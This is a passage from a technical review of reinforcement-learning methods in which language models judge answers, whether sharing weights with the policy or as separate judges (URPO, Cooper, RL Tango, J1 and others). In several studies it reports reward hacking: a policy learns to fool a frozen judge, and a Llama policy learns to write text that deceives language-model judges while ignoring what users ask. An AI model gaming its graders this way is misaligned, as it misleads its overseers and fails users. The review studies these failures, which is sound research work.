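Separate weights prevent the policy's updates from changing the judge directly. But if both networks start from the same model, the judge still isn't independent, because both inherit that model's biases, such as a preference for solemn endings.

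### URPO, a shared network that learns to judge from preference labels

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, trained one network in both roles. Each batch mixes three kinds of prompt, and GRPO trains the model on all of them:

- For a maths or coding problem, the model writes answers and a program sets the reward.
- For a preference example, the model scores several existing answers to a question. Its reward depends on how well its scores match a known ranking by people or other models.
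- For an open-ended prompt, the model writes eight answers and then scores all eight in one further response. Those scores become the rewards.

The researchers left out open-ended prompts for the first 100 steps, so the judge had some training before its scores began to affect the policy.

The reward for a preference example is Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. For N answers with judge's scores s_i and known ranks g_i (higher for better answers), it is

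$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big]$$

Each pair of answers adds +1 if the judge puts it in the right order, −1 if it puts it in the wrong order, and 0 if it gives both answers the same score. The fraction in front divides the sum by the number of pairs. For example, if people ranked story A above B and B above C, there are three pairs, so the sum is divided by 3.

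| Judge's scores for A, B, C | A and B | A and C | B and C | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 6 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| 9, 6, 6 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 9, 6, 7 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| 7, 7, 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 7, 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A judge that gives every story the same mark gets no reward, which discourages the bunching of marks that weakened the judge in the meta-rewarding experiment. The judge also learns to rank answers that it can barely tell apart instead of tying them. If it has a 60% chance of ordering B and C correctly, choosing an order gives an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for that pair, while a tie gives 0.

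Tau depends only on the order of the scores, but the policy's training also uses the distances between them. Scores of 9, 8 and 7 and scores of 9, 8 and 1 both earn a tau of 1 if the order is right. As GRPO rewards for three new stories, the first set gives advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the second gives +0.84, +0.56 and −1.40. The middle story is reinforced only with the second set, although the judge's training does nothing to make the distances accurate. A builder could avoid this by converting the scores to ranks before computing the advantages.

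Scoring all eight answers together takes one assessment, while comparing them in pairs, in both orders, would take 56. However, the combined prompt can contain about 33,000 tokens of answers, and a single list of scores does not correct for a judge that favours answers near the top.

### What URPO's judge learns from

K2 and SPARK use checked answers to train the judge. URPO uses them only to train the model's problem-solving. It trains the judge on five public collections of preference data, which contain answers that the policy didn't write. The judge changes along with the policy because they share weights, but none of the judge's training examples contain the policy's latest mistakes.

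Lu and colleagues insist on outside labels to keep the rewards independent of the model's own biases. Without such labels, they argue, a model could exploit weaknesses in its own grading instead of improving. They tested this by varying the data mix for Qwen2.5-7B. AlpacaEval, graded here by GPT-4o, measures how well the model follows open-ended instructions. The maths average covers six benchmarks, and RewardBench tests whether a judge can pick the better answer.

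| Preference : checkable : open-ended | AlpacaEval | Maths average | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 41.61 | 24.73 | 57.22 |
| 0 : 1 : 1 | – | – | 62.39 |
| 1 : 0 : 1 | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| 1 : 1 : 0 | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 44.84 | 35.66 | – |
| 3 : 1 : 1 | 42.11 | 35.77 | – |

Without preference data, the model remained a poor judge even though it trained on checkable problems. This supports using outside labels, at least for a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. The result isn't evidence against K2's procedure, because the checked answers in URPO never trained the judge. The researchers also don't report how well the policy wrote after training on this judge's scores, which would have tested their warning about exploitation more directly.

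Doubling the share of preference data, with no open-ended prompts in the mix, raised the RewardBench score only slightly further, from 85.15 to 85.31.

### How URPO compares with a separate judge

Lu and colleagues mainly compare URPO with a policy trained on scores from a separate generative reward model, which they had trained on the same preference data and then frozen. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, against 42.24 for the policy with the separate judge, and 35.66 against 32.66 on the maths average. They also report that URPO produced a better judge, which scored 85.15 on RewardBench against 83.55 for the separate one.

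The RewardBench score comes from a different model than the other two results. That model was trained on the 1 : 1 : 0 mix, which had no open-ended prompts, so it never trained on its own scores. The paper gives no RewardBench result for the 1 : 1 : 1 model, which did. The 1 : 0 : 1 model also trained on its own scores and reached 84.70 on RewardBench, so grading itself probably didn't ruin its judgment.

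| Starting model | AlpacaEval: separate judge | AlpacaEval: URPO | Maths: separate judge | Maths: URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.24 | 44.84 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 39.38 | 42.36 | 31.64 | 31.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.77 | 39.25 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with added reasoning training | 36.15 | 41.49 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

The AlpacaEval advantage appears in all four comparisons, but the three-point advantage in maths appears in only one. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B isn't in the table because its training became unstable and its performance collapsed. The researchers replaced it with a version already trained extensively on reasoning, and concluded that a base model needs some competence before this kind of training can work.

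The two methods differ in more than whether the policy and judge share weights. URPO's policy trains on preference examples, while in the other pipeline only the separate judge trains on them. Both methods use a program to grade maths answers, so better grading can't explain URPO's higher maths scores. Those scores may come from what the model learned by comparing answers. A fairer test would train both policies on the preference examples and change only the source of the scores for open-ended answers. The separate judge was also frozen throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether URPO would beat a pipeline whose separate judge kept learning.

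### DeepSeek-V4 grades its own answers without a reported ablation

DeepSeek (2026) used a shared network for a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4, whose bigger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. For tasks that a program can't easily check, DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models, which return only a number. Instead, it wrote prompts with rubrics and used the policy itself as a generative reward model. It also applied reinforcement learning directly to the policy's judging, so the network was trained to answer and to judge at the same time.

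DeepSeek claims that this brings the model's reasoning into its grading and results in "highly robust scoring". It also says that the approach needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. It supports neither claim with an ablation, and does not compare the approach with a separate judge, a frozen judge or a scalar reward model. It also does not explain how it rewards a good judgment. The human annotations may supply the right verdicts, as the preference labels do in URPO, but checked answers could also supply some of them.

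The self-grading takes place in the training of specialists. DeepSeek first trains a separate model for each area, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or following instructions, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then combines more than ten of these teachers into one final model by on-policy distillation. The final model π_θ writes answers, and training moves its word probabilities towards those of the teachers π_{E_i}, with a weight w_i for each:

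$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

DeepSeek's previous pipeline ended with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. Distillation has entirely replaced that stage, but as with Kimi K3, the final model can still inherit its teachers' mistaken preferences.

URPO mixes every kind of task in each batch and reports that the tasks help one another. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each area, and says that distillation avoids the loss of performance common in mixed training. But each specialist is trained on both answering and judging. The two reports are compatible if judging interferes less with answering in the same area than, for example, coding does with conversation, but neither tests this.

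Memory limits alone probably didn't force DeepSeek to share weights. Its distillation stage already uses more than ten teachers, so DeepSeek could have stored one more frozen copy for grading.

### SPARK-style training on code moved the model much further

In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) found a case in which sharing one set of weights may have been harmful. They adapted SPARK, which turns checked answers into extra training examples, from maths to programming. They froze the original weights of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights about 1% of the model's size.

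One run used GRPO alone, with rewards from unit tests. The other followed each GRPO phase with supervised training on examples made from the same programs. In these examples, the model either chose the better of two programs or repaired a failing one after reading its error message. Both phases updated the same adapter. The researchers trained on 311 small Python problems from the MBPP dataset and tested on 100 others and the 164 problems in HumanEval. The table gives the results after five iterations, the last that both runs reached.

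| | Tests only | With recycled programs |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| HumanEval pass@1 | 0.7963 | 0.7707 |
| Held-out MBPP pass@1 | 0.6360 | 0.6280 |
| Pass rate on training problems | 0.6723 | 0.6574 |
| Tokens per training answer | about 180 | 95 |

Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that pass every test. The run with recycled programs had moved about 34 times as far from the starting model, despite a stronger KL penalty. Its answers had shrunk from 185 tokens to 95. In a sixth iteration, its pass rate on the training problems rose to 0.6962, but its HumanEval score stayed below the untrained model's 0.7963.

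The loss on HumanEval is weak evidence by itself, since it amounts to about four problems in one run with one random seed. Batjargal and Tomuro give more weight to the KL divergence and the shorter answers, where the differences are large and grow steadily. Those measurements do show that the extra training changed the model's behaviour. They don't show that sharing weights between a policy and a judge caused the change, for several reasons:

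- Code repair dominated the extra training, with 20 times the weight of the comparisons. Single verdicts had a weight of zero, because the researchers feared that one-word targets would interfere with writing whole programs.
- When none of the model's programs passed the tests, the model learned to repair its failure by imitating MBPP's reference solution. If those solutions are terser than the model's own, this could explain part of the fall in length.
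- The recycled run had an extra phase in every iteration and therefore more updates. No baseline received the same number.
- No run used separate adapters for writing and judging, and the model's verdicts never served as rewards.

The experiment is therefore mainly a warning about mixing very different kinds of output. Batjargal and Tomuro point out that in maths, solutions, judgments and repairs all look like reasoning followed by an answer, whereas in their experiment the model switched between whole programs and one-letter choices. A builder who uses one set of weights for both roles can reduce the mismatch by training the judge to write an assessment before its verdict. Even then, a critique of a story is very different from a story, so the builder should check whether training the judge changes the fiction the model writes.

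Developers can also separate the two kinds of training within one network. *Stepwise Think-Critique* applied its critique reward only to the critique's own tokens. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly uses separate advantages for the answer and for the model's verdict on it. Its researchers credit this separation with preventing reward hacking. They also found that their model judged better than a GRPO-trained model acting as judge. But that judge had apparently been trained only to solve the task, so its weaker performance is little evidence that separate weights are a disadvantage.

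Separating the training signals controls which tokens each reward reinforces. It doesn't remove the side effect in the equation above, because training on the story's tokens still changes the weights that the judge uses.

### Separate judges that keep learning

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, tested whether a separate judge needs to keep training. They paired a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a judge of the same size, which reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and returns a score between 0 and 1. At every step, the policy trains on these scores with GRPO. The judge then trains on pairs made up of a right solution and a wrong one:

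$$L_{\mathrm{judge}} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, a, y_{\mathrm{right}}) - R(x, a, y_{\mathrm{wrong}})\big)$$

Here R is the judge's raw score and a is the reference answer. The loss falls as the judge scores the right solution further above the wrong one.

The right solution comes from the policy, and a program confirms its answer. A language model then creates the wrong solution by rewriting the right one so that it ends in a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues didn't use the policy's own rejected solutions because they didn't trust the program's rejections. On a test set, 345 of the 360 solutions that the program accepted were correct, but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct solutions, often because it couldn't find or match an answer in an unusual format. Training a judge on every rejected answer could teach it to reject good answers for their formatting.

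With a frozen judge, rewards jumped to nearly 1 around step 120, while the policy's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, dropped from 58% to below 52%. By the end, the policy averaged about 29% on five benchmarks, compared with about 55% before training. (The paper gives the final average as 38.9%, but this doesn't match its five scores.) With a judge that kept training, rewards stayed around 0.5 and the average rose to 58.0%. Using the checking program alone gave 57.5%, so updating the judge mainly made it safe to use and added little over the program.

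The frozen judge was about 89% accurate on a test set and could see the correct answer, yet the policy learned to fool it. The updated judge's accuracy on the same test set stayed around 89.7% throughout. The updates must have corrected errors that the policy was finding but the test set didn't contain. A builder therefore can't rely on a fixed set of old answers to tell whether a judge is still accurate on the policy's new ones.

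*Cooper* leaves open how to judge stories, which have no reference answer for the judge to read. Hong and colleagues also say that the computation needed to train two networks could be an obstacle at larger scale.

*RL Tango* (2025) describes a separate judge that writes out its reasoning. The policy started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the judge from Qwen2.5-7B, a more general model that was initially weaker at maths. The judge marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, then gives a final verdict. It earns a reward when that verdict matches the program's check. After 40 steps of preparation, the judge receives one update for every three policy updates.

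The researchers also limited the judge's influence. Most of the policy's reward comes from the program's check, and the weight on the judge's marks falls from 0.1 to 0.001 during training. If the policy learns to exploit the marks, it gains less from doing so as training continues.

After 200 policy steps, training with the judge averaged 46.1% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO without it. The best evidence is the rise on MATH-500 from 74.6% to 81.4%, or 34 more problems. The score on AIME 2025 doubled, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three more solutions. Both methods had the same number of policy steps, which doesn't account for the extra computation needed to update the judge and have it write an assessment of every solution.

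*Stepwise Think-Critique* tried a similar reward for individual steps, using one network as both policy and judge, and found no reliable gain. That network had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for each network in *RL Tango*, and its training differed in other ways. The results are therefore consistent with separate weights being better, but they can't prove it.

Separate weights didn't protect the judge from collapse. Early in training, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the judge soon learned to reject everything. The researchers fixed this by counting whichever kind of solution was rarer, right or wrong, more heavily. In a smaller experiment, on joining the last letters of words, they froze the judge. The policy made no progress for the first 20 steps and finished below a policy trained without a judge. When they froze the policy instead, the judge soon stopped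 improving because it had no new kinds of solution to learn from.

### Refreshing the judge at intervals

A refreshed copy is a compromise between a frozen judge and one that changes at every step. The copy stays fixed between refreshes, so if the average absolute score of the stories rises during that time, the policy has learned to write stories that this judge scores higher, and the rise can't come from a change in the judge. The developer can also test each new copy on recent checked answers and keep the old one if the new one is worse.

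Between refreshes, the policy can learn to exploit the frozen copy. In *Cooper*, a policy did this to a frozen judge in about 120 steps. Another run could take more or fewer steps, but a developer who refreshes every few hundred can't assume that the copy will stay reliable that long. Refreshing also doesn't correct errors by itself. If the live network has come to prefer solemn endings, the new copy will too.

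Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model already worked somewhat like this, because its verdicts stayed fixed for a whole round of DPO. But they didn't compare rounds of different lengths, and the closest evidence comes from a system with separate weights. In *UnifiedPlayers*, Liao, Zhao and Cao (2026) trained three networks in turn, keeping the other two fixed while each one trained. One network writes problems, another solves them using Python, and an evaluator writes programs to check the solutions. The evaluator trains last in each of three long iterations, so the solver always learns from an evaluator last updated in the previous iteration.

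Even with that delay, training the evaluator while the problem writer stayed frozen raised the average on seven maths benchmarks from 50.6% to 53.7%, over three random seeds. It also increased computation by 23%, from 312 to 384 GPU-hours. The run with a frozen evaluator didn't use the saved GPU-hours to train the solver for longer, which might have produced part of the same gain.

Liao and colleagues also tested a version in which each updated network became available to the others only in the next iteration. With the same computation, the average maths score fell from 56.4% to 54.9%. The solver's problems and the solutions that trained the evaluator were both older in this version, and either could account for the drop. The solver's evaluator was one iteration old in both versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a slower judge. The result suggests that a judge's training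 examples should come from the latest policy, even if the judge itself is updated only occasionally.

Another weakness is that training rewards the evaluator for accepting the solver's original solutions and rejecting deliberately altered copies, whether or not the originals are right. If the solver answers 399 to the odd-numbers problem, the evaluator is rewarded for accepting that answer. The evaluator's reported accuracy of 84.2% measures how well it tells originals from altered copies, not right answers from wrong ones.

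### A comparison that isolates the choice

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes a cleaner test of shared weights, in models that generate images. It compares two kinds of self-assigned reward, one based on the model's understanding of the image and the other on its confidence while generating it. Each reward is calculated with either live or frozen weights. All four runs train the same adapters with the same capacity, so any difference between a live judge and its frozen counterpart comes from the weights that calculate the reward.

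A developer of a language model could use the same design. Each run would train a single network on stories, checkable problems and judging examples. The live weights would grade the stories in one run, a copy frozen at the start would grade them in another, and copies refreshed at different intervals would grade them in the rest. Readers who don't know which run produced which story would compare the stories. If the live judge did no better than a recently refreshed copy, the copy would be the safer choice, because the developer can inspect it before its scores affect the policy.

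With adapters, this test needs little extra memory, whether it adds a second adapter for the judge or keeps several older ones for comparison. Batjargal and Tomuro's adapter had 29.9 million parameters, against about 3.1 billion for the whole model. They consider separate adapters for writing and judging the most promising next step, and know of no earlier test of this for code. Separate adapters would stop updates to the writing adapter from changing the judge, but both roles would still use the same underlying model, including any mistaken preferences it had at the start.

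## Whether judging skill carries over from checkable to open-ended tasks

Whether or not the policy and judge share weights, K2's design relies on the assumption that a judge corrected on maths and code also becomes better at judging essays, advice and conversation. The Kimi Team reports no test of this assumption.

The most direct test is to train a judge on checkable tasks and compare its verdicts on open-ended tasks with human preferences. Researchers have also trained policies on one kind of task and tested them on the other, but this tests whether the policy's skill carries over, not whether a judge's does. Comparisons of finished models are the weakest evidence, because the models' training differed in many ways.

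### What could carry over and what could not

A model judging an answer to the odd-numbers problem has to follow a series of steps, notice when one contradicts another, and apply a stated criterion however confident the answer sounds. These skills are also useful for judging stories. A judge that has practised checking proofs may be more likely to notice if the lighthouse keeper burns the letter on the first page and rereads it on the last. It may also be better at spotting advice that ignores a fact in the question.

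*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect judging skill to carry over. A label that records only whether an answer is right contains nothing specific to mathematics, so what the judge learns from it should apply outside mathematics too. The paper cites JudgeRLVR, a judge that was trained only on the correctness of maths answers but also did well on code, logic and general reasoning.

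A correctness label treats all correct answers as equivalent. If two stories both follow the brief and contain no contradictions, the label gives the judge no basis for preferring one, even when they differ in taste, tone or tact.

Training on checked outcomes may also teach the judge shortcuts. A judge comparing two answers has only two possible verdicts, so it can easily reach the right one with a bad critique. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that rewarding the verdict then reinforces the bad critique. On maths, a judge could learn to solve the problem itself, compare final answers and ignore the rest of the text, which would not help it judge a story.

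A judge can get better at comparing stories without getting better at judging style. Suppose that in 30% of story pairs, one story contradicts itself or ignores the brief, and in the other 70% the stories differ only in style. If training on checked answers raises the judge's accuracy on the flawed pairs from 70% to 90% and leaves it at 60% on the others, overall accuracy rises from 63% to 69%. Once the policy has learned to avoid such flaws and only 5% of pairs contain one, the same training raises overall accuracy by one percentage point instead of six.

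### Judges tested on human preferences

The evidence for transfer is mixed even between checkable tasks. *CoRPO* (2025) trained judges separately on maths and on code, then tested them outside their own field. The training algorithm affected how well they generalised. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained a small model on 30 competition problems, and its accuracy in judging critiques of reasoning rose by 1.24 points. Both studies tested verdicts that had known right answers.

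*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) reports that training models that handle images on one verifier's judgments raised their accuracy on new questions from MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, from 65% to 73%. On new questions from MMMU, which covers many subjects, the same training lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Accuracy on the MMMU questions used for training still rose by 3.8 points, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the decline.

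The most useful results on human preferences come from *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used GRPO to train judges that reason before giving a verdict. The judges were rewarded for each correct choice between two answers. Of the 22,000 training pairs, 5,000 came from maths, where the worse answer was one with a wrong result. The other 17,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real user requests. For these, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that answer was labelled as the worse one. From these pairs, the judge therefore mostly learns to notice an answer to the wrong question, not to recognise good writing.

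The PPE benchmark tests judging on both open-ended and checkable tasks. One half contains 10,200 pairs of chatbot answers on which people had voted. The other half contains pairs with one right and one wrong answer to questions that a program can check, and it involves no human votes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, assumes that human experts would always prefer the right answer. The table also includes models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 pieces of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and that Whitehouse and colleagues used for comparison.

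| Judge | Correctness pairs | Human preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| Llama 8B trained on R1's reasoning | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| J1, 8B | 59.2% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's reasoning | 71.1% | 66.1% |
| J1, 70B | 72.9% | 66.3% |

The smaller J1 model improved by about four points on both halves. The larger one gained 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.4 on human preferences, less than the sampling error of about half a point. At each size, training on R1's reasoning had much the same effect. Perhaps the smaller model still lacked basic skills useful for both kinds of judgment, while the larger one already had them. But human votes are noisy, and none of the judges that Whitehouse and colleagues compared on the human-preference half scored above 68.3%, so the larger model may have had little room to improve there.

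*J1* can't settle whether judging skill carries over from checkable to open-ended tasks, because most of its training pairs came from open-ended requests and it doesn't report a judge trained on the maths pairs alone. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores one answer at a time. With a single score per answer, the 70-billion-parameter version agreed with human preferences on only 50.6% of pairs, probably because tied scores counted as errors. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised this to 65.1%. A judge that looks adequate after averaging may therefore provide very little signal when its single scores are used as rewards for stories.

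Other developers of general-purpose judges haven't relied on transfer either. *S2J* (2025) uses questions with known answers for objective tasks but human preference labels for subjective ones. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) adds pairs of chat answers that differ in style, labelled by a larger model. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained their judge to use different methods for the two kinds of task. It could run code to check answers, but for safety and general helpfulness it got full reward only if it ran none.

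### Agreement on a test set did not predict a safe reward

A judge that agrees well with preferences may still be a poor source of rewards. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. In place of human readers, they used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, which they called the gold-standard judge and whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, used these judges to reward policies on open-ended prompts, and then had the gold-standard judge score the policies' answers.

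The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold-standard judge before policy training, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. "Distillation" means the judge first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Showed reward hacking |
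| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Showed reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, distillation and reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Rose to high levels |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation and reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Rose to high levels |

The judge with the highest agreement failed as a source of rewards, while the one with the lowest seemed to succeed. The two judges with agreement of about 86 also had opposite results. Of these judges, the one trained by reinforcement learning alone is the most similar to a judge trained only on checked verdicts. It failed even though its labels concerned the same qualities it had to judge. A judge trained on maths verdicts would get less information about stories from its labels.

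The apparent successes were also misleading. When Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that the policy had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that deceived language-model judges, including the gold-standard one. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help. Scores had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so a shorter experiment could have missed the change. A builder needs to test the judge before training starts and have people read the policy's answers late in the run.

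### Policies trained on one kind of task and tested on the other

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the prompts and the source of the reward separately, whereas most comparisons change both together. In every run, they trained the base model Qwen3-4B with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts. The prompts came from competition maths, web questions with known answers in many subjects, or open-ended chat. The reward came either from a check against the known answer or from a frozen reward model trained on preferences, which was never given the known answers.

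| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
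| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half maths, half chat | Check for maths, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

Training on chat improved maths and code about as much as training on maths did, but training on checked maths improved conversation much less than training on chat did. More checkable data doesn't seem to close this gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

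Part of the improvement in conversation from training on maths may reflect the weak starting point, since a base model that hasn't been fine-tuned may still have to learn to give a complete, orderly answer. A model already fine-tuned for conversation, as K2 was, would gain less from learning this.

Language models graded the conversation benchmarks. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but also rated the chat-trained policy well ahead. The policy was also well ahead on a version of Arena-Hard that corrects for length and formatting. No humans compared the answers, and Liu and colleagues' findings show why agreement between two language models isn't enough evidence.

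Training on a mix of maths and chat prompts, with the reward model scoring both, preserved the maths gains and most of the chat gains. Scoring the maths prompts with the correctness check instead raised MATH-500 by 2.4 points and lowered AlpacaEval 2 by 7.5. Yin and colleagues attribute these differences to the change of reward on maths. But in that run they also divided the chat scores by 20, to bring them closer to the scale of the check, so the chat prompts may simply have had less influence on training.

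They also trained in two stages, which doubled the total training. Training on checked maths and then on chat gave the best MATH-500 score, 83.2, and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2. When chat came first, the maths stage lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2.

Joint training doesn't always work. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a policy against a judge for open-ended requests in Indian languages, and reports that adding verifiable rewards failed. The team planned for 70% of the prompts to use the judge and 30% to use a check, but after filtering, the mixture that affected the weights was roughly 80 to 20. If every judged prompt survived, about two-fifths of the checked ones must have dropped out. Developers should therefore measure the mixture after filtering. The team hadn't compared its judge with human preferences, so a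 poor judge could also have contributed to the failure.

These experiments support using some reward that reflects preferences, because training on checked answers alone left conversational performance far behind. They don't test whether checked answers improve a judge, because the reward model in *Where and What to Reward?* stayed frozen. Replacing the maths check with that reward model lowered the MATH-500 score by only one point, which might suggest that a judge trained on preferences can also judge maths. Even that is uncertain, because chat prompts improved maths just as much. K2 relies on transfer in the opposite direction, from checkable tasks to open-ended ones.

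### What finished models can and can't show

Comparisons of finished models give mixed evidence on whether judging skill carries over. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 71.3% on the correctness half of PPE, far above GPT-4o's 57.6%, but slightly lower than GPT-4o on the human-preference half, 65.7% against 67.1%. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than both models on each half, with 76.5% on correctness and 68.0% on human preferences. The models also differ in data, size and training method, so neither comparison isolates the effect of training on checked answers.

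K2's strong creative-writing result on Arena-Hard v2.0 has the same limitation. A more serious problem is that a high score on that part of the benchmark doesn't establish that the stories are good, let alone that a judge trained on maths helped to improve them. The Llama policy that had learned to deceive its judge scored 89.6% there, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

### Training a critic by the revisions it leads to

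If checked outcomes can't teach a judge about a story's tone, a developer needs another source of correction. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, reward a critic when its advice helps the policy revise its answer. Their critic is a separate model that writes feedback, and their "actor" is the policy. The two take turns to train:

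1. The policy writes an answer, such as a lighthouse story.
2. The critic writes several critiques of it, and the policy produces a revision for each one.
3. A language-model judge reads the request, the original, the critique and the revision. It considers whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the policy followed it, whether that aspect improved, and whether the revision still fits the request. It then gives a single mark from 1 to 10.
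4. GRPO makes the critiques with the highest marks more likely.
5. The updated critic's advice leads to new revisions. Where a revision is judged better than the original, the two form a DPO pair, and the policy learns to write more like the revision at the first attempt.

The method rewards advice that the particular policy being trained can use. In a preliminary test, a judge rated a larger critic's critiques higher on their own, but on average they improved revisions little more than the smaller critic's did. After training, an 8-billion-parameter critic led to better results than a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training. Continuing to train the critic alongside the policy worked better than keeping it fixed, and the Qwen3-8B policy reached 76.72 on the WritingBench benchmark.

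This makes the feedback more specific, but a language model still judges whether a revision is better. If that judge is biased toward solemn closing paragraphs, it will approve a revision that adds one, even if human readers prefer the original. Language models also graded the final benchmarks, so these results can't rule out such a bias.

*EnGRICH* takes its criteria from people instead. Its training set has 12,000 pairs of answers with human-written critiques and 48,000 with only a preferred answer. From the critiques, a helper model learns to list the points that a good assessment should cover. A second helper then checks which points the judge gets right (m), misses (u) or gets wrong (e), and combines them into

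$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

An assessment that gets three points right, misses one and gets one wrong has a q of 6/9, or 0.67. A wrong verdict earns 0 and a right one earns 1 + λq, where λ sets how much the quality of the critique matters, so the judge can't earn the full reward by guessing. Li and colleagues report better results than their baselines on seven reward-model benchmarks. Because the training data included story preferences as well as maths and code, these results are evidence for using human criteria but don't show that judging skill transfers from checkable to open-ended tasks.

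### The experiment that would isolate the effect

A decisive test would run the same training three times and change only how the judge learns. In every run, the policy would train on the same maths, code and open-ended prompts, with a program checking the first two kinds and the judge ranking answers to the third. The runs would differ as follows:

- **Frozen judge:** nothing updates the judge after its initial fine-tuning.
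- **Judge trained on checked answers:** the policy's recent right and wrong answers to maths and coding problems update it.
- **Judge trained on preferences:** human rankings of the policy's recent open-ended answers update it.

The judge should have separate weights, so that the policy's updates can't change it. The two judges that keep learning should receive the same number of updates. The answers they train on should also be equally recent, or a difference between the judges could come from stale data instead of the kind of label.

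People would then compare the policies' answers to new open-ended prompts without knowing which run produced them. Each comparison between two runs needs about 780 independent judgments for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, or about 190 for a win rate of 60%. The experiment also needs several random seeds, since two runs with identical settings can produce different policies. The runs should be long enough for the policy to find the judge's weaknesses, which took up to 1,000 steps in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

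| Result of the blind comparisons | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Checked answers beat the frozen judge and match preferences | Checked answers provide most of the useful correction |
| Checked answers beat the frozen judge but lose to preferences | Some skill carries over, but the judge still needs preference labels |
| Checked answers do no better than the frozen judge, and preferences do | Checked answers add nothing useful on these prompts |
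| Checked answers do worse than the frozen judge | Training on checked answers damages open-ended judging |

Readers should also mark whether either answer contradicted itself, ignored an instruction or got a fact wrong. If the gain from checked answers appears only where one answer has such a fault, the judge has become better at finding errors but not at judging style. Each judge should periodically rank new pairs of answers that people have already ranked, which would help distinguish better judging from a lucky change in the policy.

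Nobody appears to have published this experiment. *Cooper* compared frozen and updated judges only on problems with reference answers, and URPO's judge never trained on checked answers. Kim and colleagues compared static and updated critics on writing, which is closer to the open-ended part of K2's loop, but they trained the critic on another language model's scores, and no people compared the results.

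## Measuring a judge's preference for its own writing

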